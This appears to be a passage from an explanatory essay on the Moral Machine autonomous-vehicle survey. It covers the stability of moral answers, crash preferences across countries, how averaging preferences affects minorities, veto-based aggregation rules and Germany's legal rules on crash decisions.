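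The researchers attributed the difference partly to what participants thought other people wanted. Some versions of the general statement told participants to separate their own opinion from society's, and comparing the versions suggested that participants mixed the two without this instruction. The general statement was about who should decide, not whom to spare. But when Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed, respondents may likewise have chosen equality partly because they believed it was the socially acceptable answer.

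Beliefs about what other people choose can affect individual choices too. In a fourth experiment, de Melo and colleagues told 200 participants how others had supposedly chosen. Those who heard that most people had chosen the wall chose it more often than those who heard that few had. The Moral Machine showed users how their answers compared with other users' at the end of a session. This probably had little effect, because first sessions alone gave similar results.

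Whether such influence makes an answer worse is debatable. A person choosing a rule for everyone has good reason to consider what others could accept. But a survey meant to find out what the public thinks could show a consensus that does not exist if everyone answers by guessing what others think.

### First answers and second answers

The article in The Conversation also objected that an online quiz captures what people think before they have used their judgment. A car does not panic, so its makers could program it with people's considered views instead of their first reactions. Some critics reject the data altogether as a guide to policy, including Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019), whose letter to *Nature* was titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The evidence from the sliders and the equality option supports rejecting the data on gender, fitness and status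 more strongly than the data on the number of lives.

Asking people the same question again is one way to find out whether their answer reflects a settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs in every session and changed the order so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

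In the second study, when almost everyone agreed about a pair, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. For the controversial pairs, 10–18% of answers across the two studies went against the person's usual choice. Participants took longer over these pairs, and slower answers tended to be less stable. A slow answer may therefore reflect how hard someone finds a dilemma rather than how carefully they have formed a view.

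Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, 6–20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. Answers changed more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. Some participants seemed to consider fewer features over time, while others changed in no clear direction. Computer models that predicted participants' answers had error rates 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

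These decisions were about kidneys, and people may change their answers more or less often in crash dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) that used dilemmas closer to a crash, about sacrificing some people to save others. Between 8% and 20% of its participants switched to the opposite judgment.

Random changes of this kind do not simply cancel out in an AMCE. If people give the opposite of their settled answer with probability q, then

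measured effect = settled effect × (1 − 2q)

If q is 0.10, a settled effect of 0.61 would appear as 0.49, the Moral Machine's figure for age. Random switching makes a preference look weaker but cannot reverse it unless people switch more than half the time. Because people switch more often in difficult cases, switching could also exaggerate the gap between strong and weak preferences.

Non-random changes are harder to deal with. If someone comes to think after several sessions that a patient's history of drinking should not matter, the later answers may be the better guide. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone often cannot show whether a person has changed their mind or lost concentration. The Moral Machine's designers collected most of their data from short visits, so they would have even less evidence for telling the two apart.

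### Answers without an opinion

Some respondents may have had no view to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about people who rate chatbot answers. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

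Some answers to crash dilemmas seem unlikely to record norms that people hold. Most visitors to the Moral Machine probably had no prior opinion about whether a car should hit a doctor or an athlete, and they could not answer "don't know". Caro-Burnett and Kaneko included three cases in which a driver killed three people to save one or two of the same age group. About 35% of participants failed to disapprove in at least one of them. When the researchers interviewed people who had answered this way in early trials, a few said they had not understood the task, and more admitted they had answered untruthfully because they feared being monitored. None said they had been unwilling to take an action that would harm people.

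Such answers would do little damage if they were evenly spread, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers can lean in one direction. In ratings of how harmful chatbot prompts were, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Nobody knows whether the same would happen with crash dilemmas, which are very different.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a genuine preference should stay the same when the question is reworded and when it is asked again several weeks later. The preference for saving more lives has held up fairly well under rewording, except among the substantial minority who would rather leave the choice to chance, but the preference for high-status people has not. Age is harder to judge, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods may be picking up "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that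 have yet to be solidified". If that is true of age, there is no settled public norm yet for a survey to find, and the regulator's wording of the question will partly determine the answer.

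## How much do crash preferences differ between societies?

If the forced choices or the mix of people who visited the website distorted every country's results equally, the differences between countries would stay the same. A comparison between countries can therefore be accurate even if the individual figures are all off by the same amount.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and territories, whose samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 respondents. The researchers calculated nine AMCEs for each country and standardised them:

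z = (country's AMCE − average across countries) / standard deviation across countries

Each country then has nine coordinates. The team used hierarchical clustering, which starts with 130 countries, each as its own cluster, and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. This produces a tree, and cutting it near the top leaves three branches.

| Cluster | Typical members | What sets its respondents apart |
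|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preferences for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French ties | Stronger preferences for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

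The three clusters barely differ in their preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people who cross legally. Language does not seem to explain the clusters, because nearly the same ones appeared when the team used only answers from people who relied on the pictures.

The clusters match familiar cultural regions only roughly. The team also cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine regions of a well-known map of world cultures. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common region in their cluster, far more than in random groupings. But the United States shared a cluster with Vietnam and Tunisia as well as with Canada and Britain, and Brazil shared one with Poland and Russia.

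### Same direction, different strength

The unstandardised AMCEs show the actual size of the differences between countries. The ranges below are approximate because they come from the team's plots. The last column converts them into shares of choices.

| Preference for sparing | National AMCEs | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| More lives | 0.37 to 0.6 | 69–80% |
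| The young | 0.3 to 0.64 | 65–82% |
| People crossing legally | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| People of high status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| The fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% |
| Women | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| Pedestrians | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| Whoever is safe if the car stays on course | 0 to 0.1 | 50–55% |

Countries differ mainly in the strength of these preferences, not in their direction. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, checked the published data and found that respondents in all 130 countries tended to spare more lives, the young and people of high status. Awad and colleagues report that every country also favoured pedestrians who cross legally. Reversals are plausible only for preferences close to zero. For example, respondents favoured women in all but a few countries.

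A difference in strength can still lead to opposite decisions when two preferences conflict. Suppose people in two countries want cars to save more lives and to spare the young, and a car must hit either two elderly people or one child. People in both countries give youth a weight of 0.5. The car should save the two elderly people in the country where an extra life has a weight of 0.6, but the child in the country where it has a weight of 0.4.

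### Scores that stretch small gaps

Standardising gives every attribute the same spread, however little countries disagree about it. National AMCEs span about 0.4 for humans over pets but only about 0.1 for staying on course. After standardisation, a gap of 0.02 on staying on course, or one choice in a hundred, can separate two countries as much as a gap of 0.08 on pets. This is reasonable for clustering, because otherwise the attributes with the widest ranges would dominate, but it means a chart of z-scores can make a trivial disagreement look large.

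The Moral Machine's public results page uses a different scale with a similar effect:

score = (country's AMCE − weakest AMCE) / (strongest AMCE − weakest AMCE)

Of the 117 countries ranked, the one with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives, but its respondents were not indifferent to numbers. Ng and Kasneci point out that Japan's AMCE is 0.374, which means that respondents there saved the larger group in about 69% of cases. If the strongest national AMCE is about 0.6, the scores of four countries convert as follows.

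| Country | Normalised score | Approximate AMCE | Larger group saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.53 | 76% |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.49 | 75% |
| China | 0.21 | 0.42 | 71% |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.37 | 69% |

The United States and Japan are more than two thirds of the scale apart, but their respondents' choices differ by only about 8 percentage points.

A country's score also depends on which other countries are in the ranking. In the full dataset, Guernsey and Réunion have the strongest preferences for the young, but the results page seems to leave them out. Ng and Kasneci found that including them would change the age scores of these four countries by up to 0.12.

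Small territories may top such a ranking partly by chance. If 101 respondents each made 17 decisions, the website's average, they would judge about 260 dilemmas about age. Even if all these answers were independent, the AMCE would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.1, while the full range across countries is only about 0.3.

### What goes with the differences

Awad and colleagues compared the national preferences with other facts about each country. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

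| Countries with more of this | tended to show a stronger | Rank correlation | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | preference for more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | preference for the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | preference for people crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | preference for people crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | preference for high status | 0.41 | 98 |
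| Health and survival of women relative to men | preference for women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the US | difference from US preferences overall | 0.49 | 72 |

The team suggests explanations for several of these correlations but does not claim to have found the causes. Collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people, which may weaken the preference for sparing the young. In countries with weak institutions, people see others break rules more often, so they may be more forgiving of jaywalkers.

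The correlations are moderate, and some of the differences behind them are small. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law was associated with an increase of only 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing people crossing legally. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographic distance from the United States together explained 18% of the variation in how much countries' preferences differed from American ones. The individualism scores also have a sampling problem because they come largely from surveys of IBM employees.

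Cluster averages can hide differences between countries. Countries differ in how much their respondents favour people who cross legally, but the cluster averages are nearly the same. The Eastern cluster, for instance, includes both Japan and Pakistan, which have very different institutions.

### Who answers for a poor country?

The link between a country's inequality and its respondents' preference for sparing high-status people may partly reflect who visited the website. Awad and colleagues suggest that high-status people may be overrepresented among their respondents, especially in very unequal countries.

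Differences in who visits the website could inflate the gap between countries. Suppose the publics of two countries both have an AMCE of 0.30 for high status. In one country the website attracts a cross-section of people, but in the other it attracts mostly rich people, and the AMCE among respondents there is 0.40. The data would then show a gap of 0.10, even though the two publics have the same AMCE.

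Selection can also hide a real gap between societies, for example if only connected, educated people find the website and they make up 80% of a rich country but 20% of a poor one.

| AMCE for age | Connected and educated | Everyone else | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Poor country | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The true gap is 0.19, but the website would find a gap of 0.04.

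The website may overstate how much societies differ on status, but it seems more likely to understate differences in most other preferences. Its visitors all had internet access and were probably often young and educated, so visitors from different countries may be more alike than the countries' populations are. Income and education made little difference to respondents' answers, which suggests that the distortion is small, but that comparison covers only people who were online. The team also tried post-stratification only for the United States, where internet users are least likely to be an unrepresentative minority.

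There is a little evidence about people the Moral Machine website would have missed. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study of indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia. They were less inclined than Canadians to put the greater good above rules against harming people. Hardly anyone like them can have used the website, so its Indonesian data probably represent a much narrower group than the country's population.

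### Other dilemmas and other samples

The same website also offered three versions of the *trolley problem*, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 responses, with at least 200 people from each country. In the first version, a man can flip a switch to send a runaway railway car towards one person instead of five. In the second, the side track loops back towards the five, so they survive only because the one person's body stops the car. In the third, he can push a large person off a footbridge to stop the car.

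Averaged across countries, 81% of respondents approved of the sacrifice in the first version, 72% in the second and 51% in the third. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but approval levels differed, with Americans approving much more often than Chinese or Japanese respondents. The researchers warn against treating this gap as the typical difference between East and West, because Americans were among the most willing Westerners, while the Chinese and Japanese were among the least willing Asians. The normalised scores call for similar caution, because Japan is the extreme case for sparing more lives.

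One possible explanation is *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, it had a correlation of 0.67 with approval of the switch. Earlier research found that people who approve of such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which could matter more where friends are hard to replace. Awad and colleagues note that this social pressure might change what people believe or only what they are willing to say. In the second case, part of the difference between countries would be in what people report rather than in the norms they hold.

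The study also shows that sampling noise can be mistaken for cultural differences. Countries with small samples seemed to differ in how much more their respondents approved of the first version than of the second, but most of this variation disappeared among countries with larger samples. The approval gap between the second and third versions still varied among countries with large samples, which suggests real cultural differences in how people feel about pushing someone.

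All these respondents came from the Moral Machine website, and about a third were young, college-educated men. The study therefore can't test whether self-selection distorted the crash results. Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) provide better evidence, from random samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. In all three versions of the trolley problem they used, the Chinese respondents were less willing to sacrifice one person. At least this difference between Americans and Chinese probably isn't caused by who visits a website.

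Smaller studies can be misleading. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, surveyed 659 people online and found that Russians were less willing to approve of a sacrifice than Americans, Britons and Canadians. Larger random samples had shown no such gap between Russians and Americans. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) cites a review of 14 earlier comparisons that found the evidence sparse and mixed. The paper concludes from larger studies since then that people everywhere rank the types of dilemma in the same order but differ in how acceptable they find the sacrifice.

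Few studies with other samples have directly compared crash preferences between countries. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), a survey in Britain and Japan, British respondents generally favoured saving the most lives, while Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians. The researchers describe this as consistent with the Moral Machine. But the Moral Machine's three clusters hardly differed on pedestrians, so they would not have predicted the result, although Japan may be unusual within its cluster. The researchers suggest that the Japanese preference could reflect cultural values, lower car ownership or recent news about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians. If the news is the cause, the preference could change within a few years.

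### Do language models adjust to the country?

Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine's national scores to test language models that might control robots in homes, schools and public places. In their scenarios, a robot had to decide whom to help first. In a hotel fire, for example, it had to choose between three wheelchair users and one. Four models, all since superseded, made 57,600 choices in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, as if serving the United States, China, Japan and Mexico.

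For each pair of countries, the researchers checked whether a model favoured the larger group more often in the country whose Moral Machine respondents did so more strongly. They did the same for age and status, and summarised the results as

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The overall score was 0.086, close to the 0 expected if the models' answers were unrelated to the national differences. The best model, Mistral Large, scored 0.315. In nearly half of the results on larger versus smaller groups, a model gave identical answers for all four countries.

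The national differences are so small that a perfect score was unrealistic. Each result came from 100 choices, so even a model that matched the national rates of saving more lives (69%, 71%, 75% and 76%) would often put two countries in the wrong order by chance. Such a model would average only about 0.5, and the actual models scored much lower than that.

Some models also reversed weak preferences. In 27% of the Japanese results, a model correctly showed a weaker preference than for other countries, but weakened it so much that it mostly favoured the smaller group, the older person or the person of lower status. This happened in 18% of the Chinese results and 8% of the American and Mexican ones. On average, respondents in none of these countries had those preferences.

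Telling the models which country they were in did not help overall. Adding reasoning instructions and examples of what people there tend to prefer raised the score to 0.319, but the examples contained much of the answer. Ng and Kasneci also acknowledge that they could not verify whether national differences over whom a car should spare also apply to whom a robot should help first. If those differences do not apply, a model whose answers did not reflect them may have been right.

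### Disagreement inside each country

Respondents from the same country also disagree with one another, so knowing a respondent's country does little to predict any single answer. As a rough comparison, if respondents chose at random, saving the larger group at their country's overall rate, two Americans would disagree in 36% of cases, an American and a Japanese respondent in 40%, and two Japanese respondents in 43%. These figures overstate how much people differ, because some of the variation comes from the details of the dilemmas.

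Personal characteristics can matter about as much as nationality. In the worldwide data, men were about 6 percentage points less likely than women to spare female characters. Respondents who were one standard deviation more religious were 9 percentage points more likely to spare humans over pets. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between American and Japanese respondents on saving the larger group.

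## What does averaging do to groups that disagree?

Respondents from the same country often disagree, so even a policy based only on local answers has to overrule some of them. People can probably accept being overruled occasionally, but a group that is overruled nearly every time has more reason to object, because the same policy governs every crash.

Feffer and colleagues worked out how often each side wins when a system averages people's preference vectors, as the voting system built on the Moral Machine does. Their model has a majority and a minority, whose share of the population is α. Everyone within a group has the same vector. Every vector has length 1, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights.

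Suppose the majority wants cars to favour passengers, the minority wants them to favour pedestrians, and both want to save more lives. The angle φ between the two groups' vectors widens as they care more about *who* survives relative to how many.

### The share of disputes a minority wins

A group compares two outcomes by applying its weights to the difference between them. That difference is a vector, an arrow pointing from the first outcome to the second. A group prefers the second outcome if the arrow points less than 90° away from the group's own vector of weights, and the first outcome otherwise. Two groups whose vectors are φ degrees apart therefore disagree only about arrows that fall within two opposite wedges, each φ degrees wide. If arrows are equally likely to point in every direction, the groups disagree in 2φ/360, or φ/180, of all cases. For example, groups 90° apart disagree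 in half of all cases, and groups 150° apart disagree in five sixths.

The averaged vector lies between the two groups, at some angle ψ from the majority's. By the same reasoning, it departs from the majority's choice in ψ/180 of cases. The minority wins all of these, because an average of two vectors never contradicts both at once. Therefore

minority's share of disputes = (ψ/180) / (φ/180) = ψ/φ

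Adding the two weighted vectors gives the angle ψ:

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

If a minority makes up 30% of the population and its preferences are at 90° to the majority's, tan ψ is 0.3/0.7, so ψ is 23.2° and the minority wins 23.2/90, or 26%, of disputes. The minority wins a smaller share as the angle between the groups grows.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
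|---|---|
| 30° | 30% |
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 4% |

Averaging reduces the minority's influence because opposing weights cancel. Where the groups directly disagree, only the majority's surplus weight remains in the average. When their weights point in exactly opposite directions (180°), the average reflects none of the minority's view, and the minority loses every dispute.

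The countries in the Moral Machine data are much closer together than that. Baharav and colleagues report that the vectors of 137 countries differ by 21° on average and by 54° at most. Even at 54°, a 30% minority would win about 29% of disputes. The worst-served country would agree with about 81% of the averaged vector's choices between randomly generated options.

But each country's vector summarises many residents, so it hides disagreements among them. Individuals in two other datasets were much further apart than the countries were. The vectors of 404 people who judged kidney patients differed by 57° on average and by up to 147°, and those of 19 people involved in the food donation service differed by 62° on average. Individual Moral Machine visitors may be just as far apart, but each gave only about 14 answers, which is too few to measure this well.

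### When the assumptions fail

The percentages in the table depend on the mix of cases, which real traffic is unlikely to spread evenly in all directions. Suppose that being a passenger is worth two extra lives to the majority, and being a pedestrian is worth two extra lives to the minority. The majority would spare the pedestrians only if they outnumbered the passengers by more than two, while the minority would spare them unless the passengers outnumbered *them* by more than two. For a 30% minority, the average sets the threshold at

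0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.8

so the car spares pedestrians if they outnumber the passengers by at least one.

Leaving out ties, the groups disagree when the pedestrians are one fewer, equal in number or one more, and the minority wins only when they are one more. It wins a third of disputes if the three cases are equally common, slightly more than its share of the population, but none if the numbers are always equal. The angle formula gives 20% for these two groups, which are 127° apart. A regulator would therefore need to know how often each kind of crash happens before predicting how a minority would fare.

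The outcome also depends on the lengths of voters' vectors. Noothigattu and colleagues did not scale the vectors to the same length, so people who answer more consistently count for more. If the minority's vectors were twice as long as the majority's, a 30% minority at 90° would win 45% of disputes, rather than the 26% they would win with equal lengths. This is how the lone voter C could outweigh A and B in the earlier example.

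*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) removes this advantage by scaling each stakeholder's vector to length 1 before taking the ordinary average. This prevents consistent people from dominating, but it also creates the conditions under which Feffer and colleagues found that minorities lose out.

Real groups are not uniform. Feffer and colleagues assumed they were to keep the analysis simple, but they maintain that the problem persists when members differ. Disagreement within a group shortens its average vector, so a divided minority has even less influence than the formula predicts. A divided majority also loses influence, which helps a united minority.

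### Groups missing from the sample

Averaging can magnify the bias in a self-selected sample. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the public but only 15% of a website's respondents. If the group's preferences are 90° from everyone else's, the share of disputes it wins falls from 26% to 11%. At 150°, it falls from 12.5% to 4%. Halving the group's share of the sample cuts its influence by more than half, and the proportional loss grows with the disagreement.

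The effect is largest when a sampling error turns a majority into a minority. At 150°, a group with 60% of the votes wins about three quarters of disputes. If a group that is a majority of the population makes up only 40% of the respondents, the policy will therefore side against it in about three quarters of disputes.

Underrepresenting a group doesn't matter much if its members agree with everyone else. Women were underrepresented among the Moral Machine's survey-takers, for instance, but their vectors are probably close to men's. The problem is more serious for people who are both rare in the sample and unlike the rest of it. A survey of volunteers cannot identify them, because it doesn't show what absent people think.

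### What a group gains by misreporting

So far, everyone has answered honestly. Feffer and colleagues also asked what happens when each group can report any vector it likes, knowing what the other reports. Whatever a minority reports, it cannot turn the average further from the majority's reported vector than

arcsin(α / (1 − α))

which is 25.4° for a minority of 30%. It reaches this maximum by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting average. If the groups are really 150° apart and the majority is honest, the minority does best to report a vector only 115° away. Understating its disagreement reduces the cancellation and raises its share of disputes from 12.5% to 17%.

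The majority can do even better by choosing its report so that the average falls exactly on its own true vector, whatever the minority reports. For instance, if the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector, the majority can report one 25.4° to the other side of its true vector, and the two distortions cancel.

In a *pure-strategy equilibrium*, each group makes a definite report and neither could gain by changing its report alone. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever such an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, one exists whenever the groups are less than about 155° apart. For a 45% minority, the limit is about 125°. Beyond these limits, whatever definite reports the groups make, one group could always gain by changing its own.

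They argue informally that members would not need to coordinate if everyone knows the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. This seems doubtful with more than a million voters, since a single report hardly moves the average and few people would bother to calculate the best lie. Also, visitors to the Moral Machine answered dilemmas instead of reporting vectors, and no real policy depended on their answers.

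An organised campaign is easier to imagine, especially if a regulator announced that cars would follow the results. Under the original voting system, supporters could increase their weights without any geometry by applying the same rigid rule to every dilemma.

### Changing who votes or what they want

Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that the result can be manipulated even if every respondent is honest. Outsiders can change who takes part or what the participants value. Some of Baum's examples are extreme, including killing people with rival views, but others are familiar from elections, such as discouraging opponents from voting.

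To influence a crash policy, a taxi company could send the survey to all its passengers, or a cyclists' association to all its members. If a group whose preferences are 150° from everyone else's raised its share of respondents from 50% to 70%, the share of disputes decided in its favor would rise from 50% to 87.5%. Advertising about dangerous pedestrians might have a similar effect by changing people's minds.

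Designers have even more opportunities to influence the result, because several choices of standing, measurement and aggregation may be ethically defensible. As Baum notes, they can work out which of these would produce the result they want and choose it for that reason. A manufacturer could calculate its policy three ways, weighting countries by visitors, by population and equally, and publish only the argument for the version it prefers. Requiring designers to publish their method before collecting answers would make this harder.

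Baum does not consider all such influence bad. Open debate and ethics teaching also change people's values. Someone therefore has to decide which influence is acceptable, and the survey cannot provide the standard because the influence changes its results.

### Other ways to combine the answers

The table compares five rules for a 30% minority, assuming uniform groups, honest answers, vectors of length 1 and cases spread evenly in all directions.

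| Rule | Disputes won at 90° | Disputes won at 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 26% | 12.5% |
| Median weight for each feature | 0% | 0% |
| One person chosen at random | 30% on average | 30% on average |
| Angular mean | 30% | 30% |
| Two separate models and a majority vote | 0% | 0% |

Taking the median weight for each feature limits the influence of voters with very large weights. In the earlier example, the medians match voter B's weights, so the car spares the two adults, as A and B both wanted. No individual can gain by misreporting, although a group acting together still can. But if more than half the voters share the same weights, those weights become the medians, and the minority loses every dispute even if everyone is honest. The *geometric median*, which minimises the total distance to all the voters' weight vectors, has the same defect, and individuals can sometimes manipulate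 it.

The system could draw one respondent at random and follow that person's vector. Nobody has a reason to lie, since any answer might become the policy, and on average each group prevails in proportion to its size. But economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. A single draw would give a 30% minority a 30% chance of winning every dispute for as long as the policy lasts. A new draw for each crash would treat identical crashes differently, and occasionally the car would follow someone whose views almost everybody rejects. A single person's fitted vector also keeps the personal errors that averaging would mostly remove.

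Baharav and colleagues propose the **angular mean**, which minimises the average squared angle to the voters' vectors. With two groups, this places the policy at αφ from the majority, so the minority wins exactly its share of disputes at any angle below 180°. With more groups, they proved a weaker guarantee that a group with share α agrees with at least a fraction α of all choices, disputed or not. This guarantees little to small groups, since a car that chose at random would agree with everyone half the time. The proof assumes that cases are spread evenly in all directions, though the rule also did well in tests with other distributions.

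The ordinary average can fail to meet even this low standard. Baharav and colleagues reduced the Moral Machine data to the two features that divided countries most, which increased the average angle between countries to 80°. Under the ordinary average, the worst-served country received 0.4 times its proportional share of agreement, compared with 1.9 times under the angular mean.

However, the angular mean is easy to manipulate. A 30% minority whose true preferences are 90° from those of an honest majority could report preferences almost 180° away and win about 60% of disputes. The rule also behaves oddly when groups really are almost opposite. If they disagree only about passengers and pedestrians, it compromises by giving a large weight to a feature neither group cares about, such as fitness.

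Noothigattu and colleagues suggested using several typical models instead of one, which would keep opposing views separate, but they left open how to find the models and how to combine them. Their proof that voting rules agree would not apply to several models, so someone would have to choose a rule. If each model gets votes in proportion to the number of people it represents, a 70% majority wins every two-option dispute.

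*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) goes further by keeping every individual model and combining their outputs with voting rules meant to give groups proportional influence over many decisions. But if the same dispute recurs, a rule that always settles it the same way lets one side win every time. To give the minority 30% of these cases, the rule has to depend on chance or on who won before. This may be acceptable when a charity distributes food every day, but it would be hard to tell a pedestrian's family that she died because people who favour pedestrians had got their way in the previous crash.

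**Separate policies by country.** Giving each country its own average helps when disagreements follow borders. Imagine two equally large countries whose residents belong to two groups 150° apart. One group makes up 70% of the first country and 30% of the second. Under a joint policy, each group wins half of all disputes. Under separate policies, each local majority wins 87.5%, so the average resident gets their way in

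0.7 × 87.5% + 0.3 × 12.5% = 65%

of disputes. The local minorities pay for this, because their share falls from 50% to 12.5%. If the same group were in the majority in both countries, separate policies would change nothing. Dividing the data also leaves some countries with too few respondents for a reliable policy of their own.

### Letting groups rule policies out

All these rules try to find one policy for everyone. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues instead ask which options society should reject. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The researchers give three reasons to reject an option: too few voters accept it, it disproportionately burdens a united minority, or a clearly better option exists.

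Their veto rule deals with the second reason. A coalition with a share *s* of the voters can block an option if

- every member finds the option unacceptable, and
- every member prefers the same set of other options to it, and that set contains more than a fraction 1 − *s* of all the options.

With 100 options, a coalition of 30% can block an option only if there are more than 70 others that all its members prefer. If the members share the same ranking, they can block their worst 29 options, whatever the other 70% want. A coalition of 10% with a shared ranking can block its worst nine. Coalitions whose members disagree about which options are worst can block fewer.

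If a group could veto a larger share of the options than its share of the voters, there could be no options left to choose from. For example, if any half of the voters could block 60% of the options, two halves with opposite preferences would together block all of them.

This rule protects united minorities but can let through options that most people reject for different reasons. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a second version that compares a coalition's size with the number of voters who accept the option, instead of with the number of all voters. If everyone outside a 30% coalition accepts an option, the coalition's blocking power is 30/70, or about 43%. Half the voters can block anything they all find unacceptable, so at least half accept every option that remains.

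The researchers tested these rules on Moral Machine data, with 137 countries as the voters. They fitted 24 weights to each country's answers and generated policies in sets of 100, giving each policy 24 random weights. In half of the 60 simulated elections, each country approved its favourite 20%, 30% or 40% of the policies. In the rest, it approved any policy that matched its preferences on more than half of the dilemmas where those preferences were strong.

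| Rule | Median approval of the least popular surviving policy | Surviving policies per election that at least one country rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by at least half the countries | 52% | 27 |
| Proportional veto | 28% | 34 |
| Approval-weighted veto | 61% | 26 |
| Approval-weighted veto, then removal of clearly worse policies | 100% | 0 |

In all 60 elections, the proportional veto let through at least one policy that most countries rejected. The last rule in the table left only policies that all 137 countries approved, and every election had at least one such policy.

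The experiment is weaker evidence about protecting minorities, because it included hardly any. In the Moral Machine test, simple majority approval never let through a policy that a coalition could have vetoed, presumably because the countries' vectors were so similar. The veto therefore added nothing. When the votes came from 301 people's views on kidney patients, majority approval let such a policy through in 37 of 60 elections. Using countries as voters also hides any minority inside them. Agreement may have been easier, too, because random weights produce some policies that count saving certain people as a loss, which most countries would readily reject.

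A veto also has drawbacks. It usually leaves several policies, so someone still has to choose among them. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest, and they leave for future work the question of how easily a coalition could gain by exaggerating its objections.

The result also depends on who writes the list of options. Suppose a united 30% strongly objects to 20 of 100 policies and can block them all. If the designer adds another 100 policies that the group dislikes even more, it can block only the 59 it dislikes most out of 200. Those 59 are all new policies, so the group can no longer block the original 20.

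## What follows when a car acts on norms its society does not hold?

A manufacturer that used the Moral Machine's worldwide averages in Germany would face legal obstacles before public opposition. German authorities could not license a car that favoured a child over a pensioner because of their ages, however many people preferred this. Researchers also predict public anger, and a mismatch could plausibly change who gets hurt in ordinary traffic, but the evidence for these consequences is much weaker.

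### The rules already in force

Germany was the first country to issue official guidance on crash decisions. A former constitutional judge chaired its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, a member of Daimler's management board and the president of the national automobile club. The members questioned outside experts and rode in test vehicles, but they do not mention a survey of the public in their account of their work.

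Two of their 20 rules directly concern the Moral Machine's attributes. Rule 7 puts protecting human life before protecting animals or property. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

The Commission found it harder to decide whether a car should take the number of lives into account. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 2006, in a case about the Aviation Security Act, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The Commission saw a possible difference for cars, because when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. A program that minimised casualties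 might be acceptable on the same grounds if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

The members nevertheless refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They could not agree on cases where everyone is already in danger and the only question is how many can be saved. Rule 9 therefore states only that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

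On 23 August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. A binding law followed in 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. The bill barred the system from weighting people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone's life.

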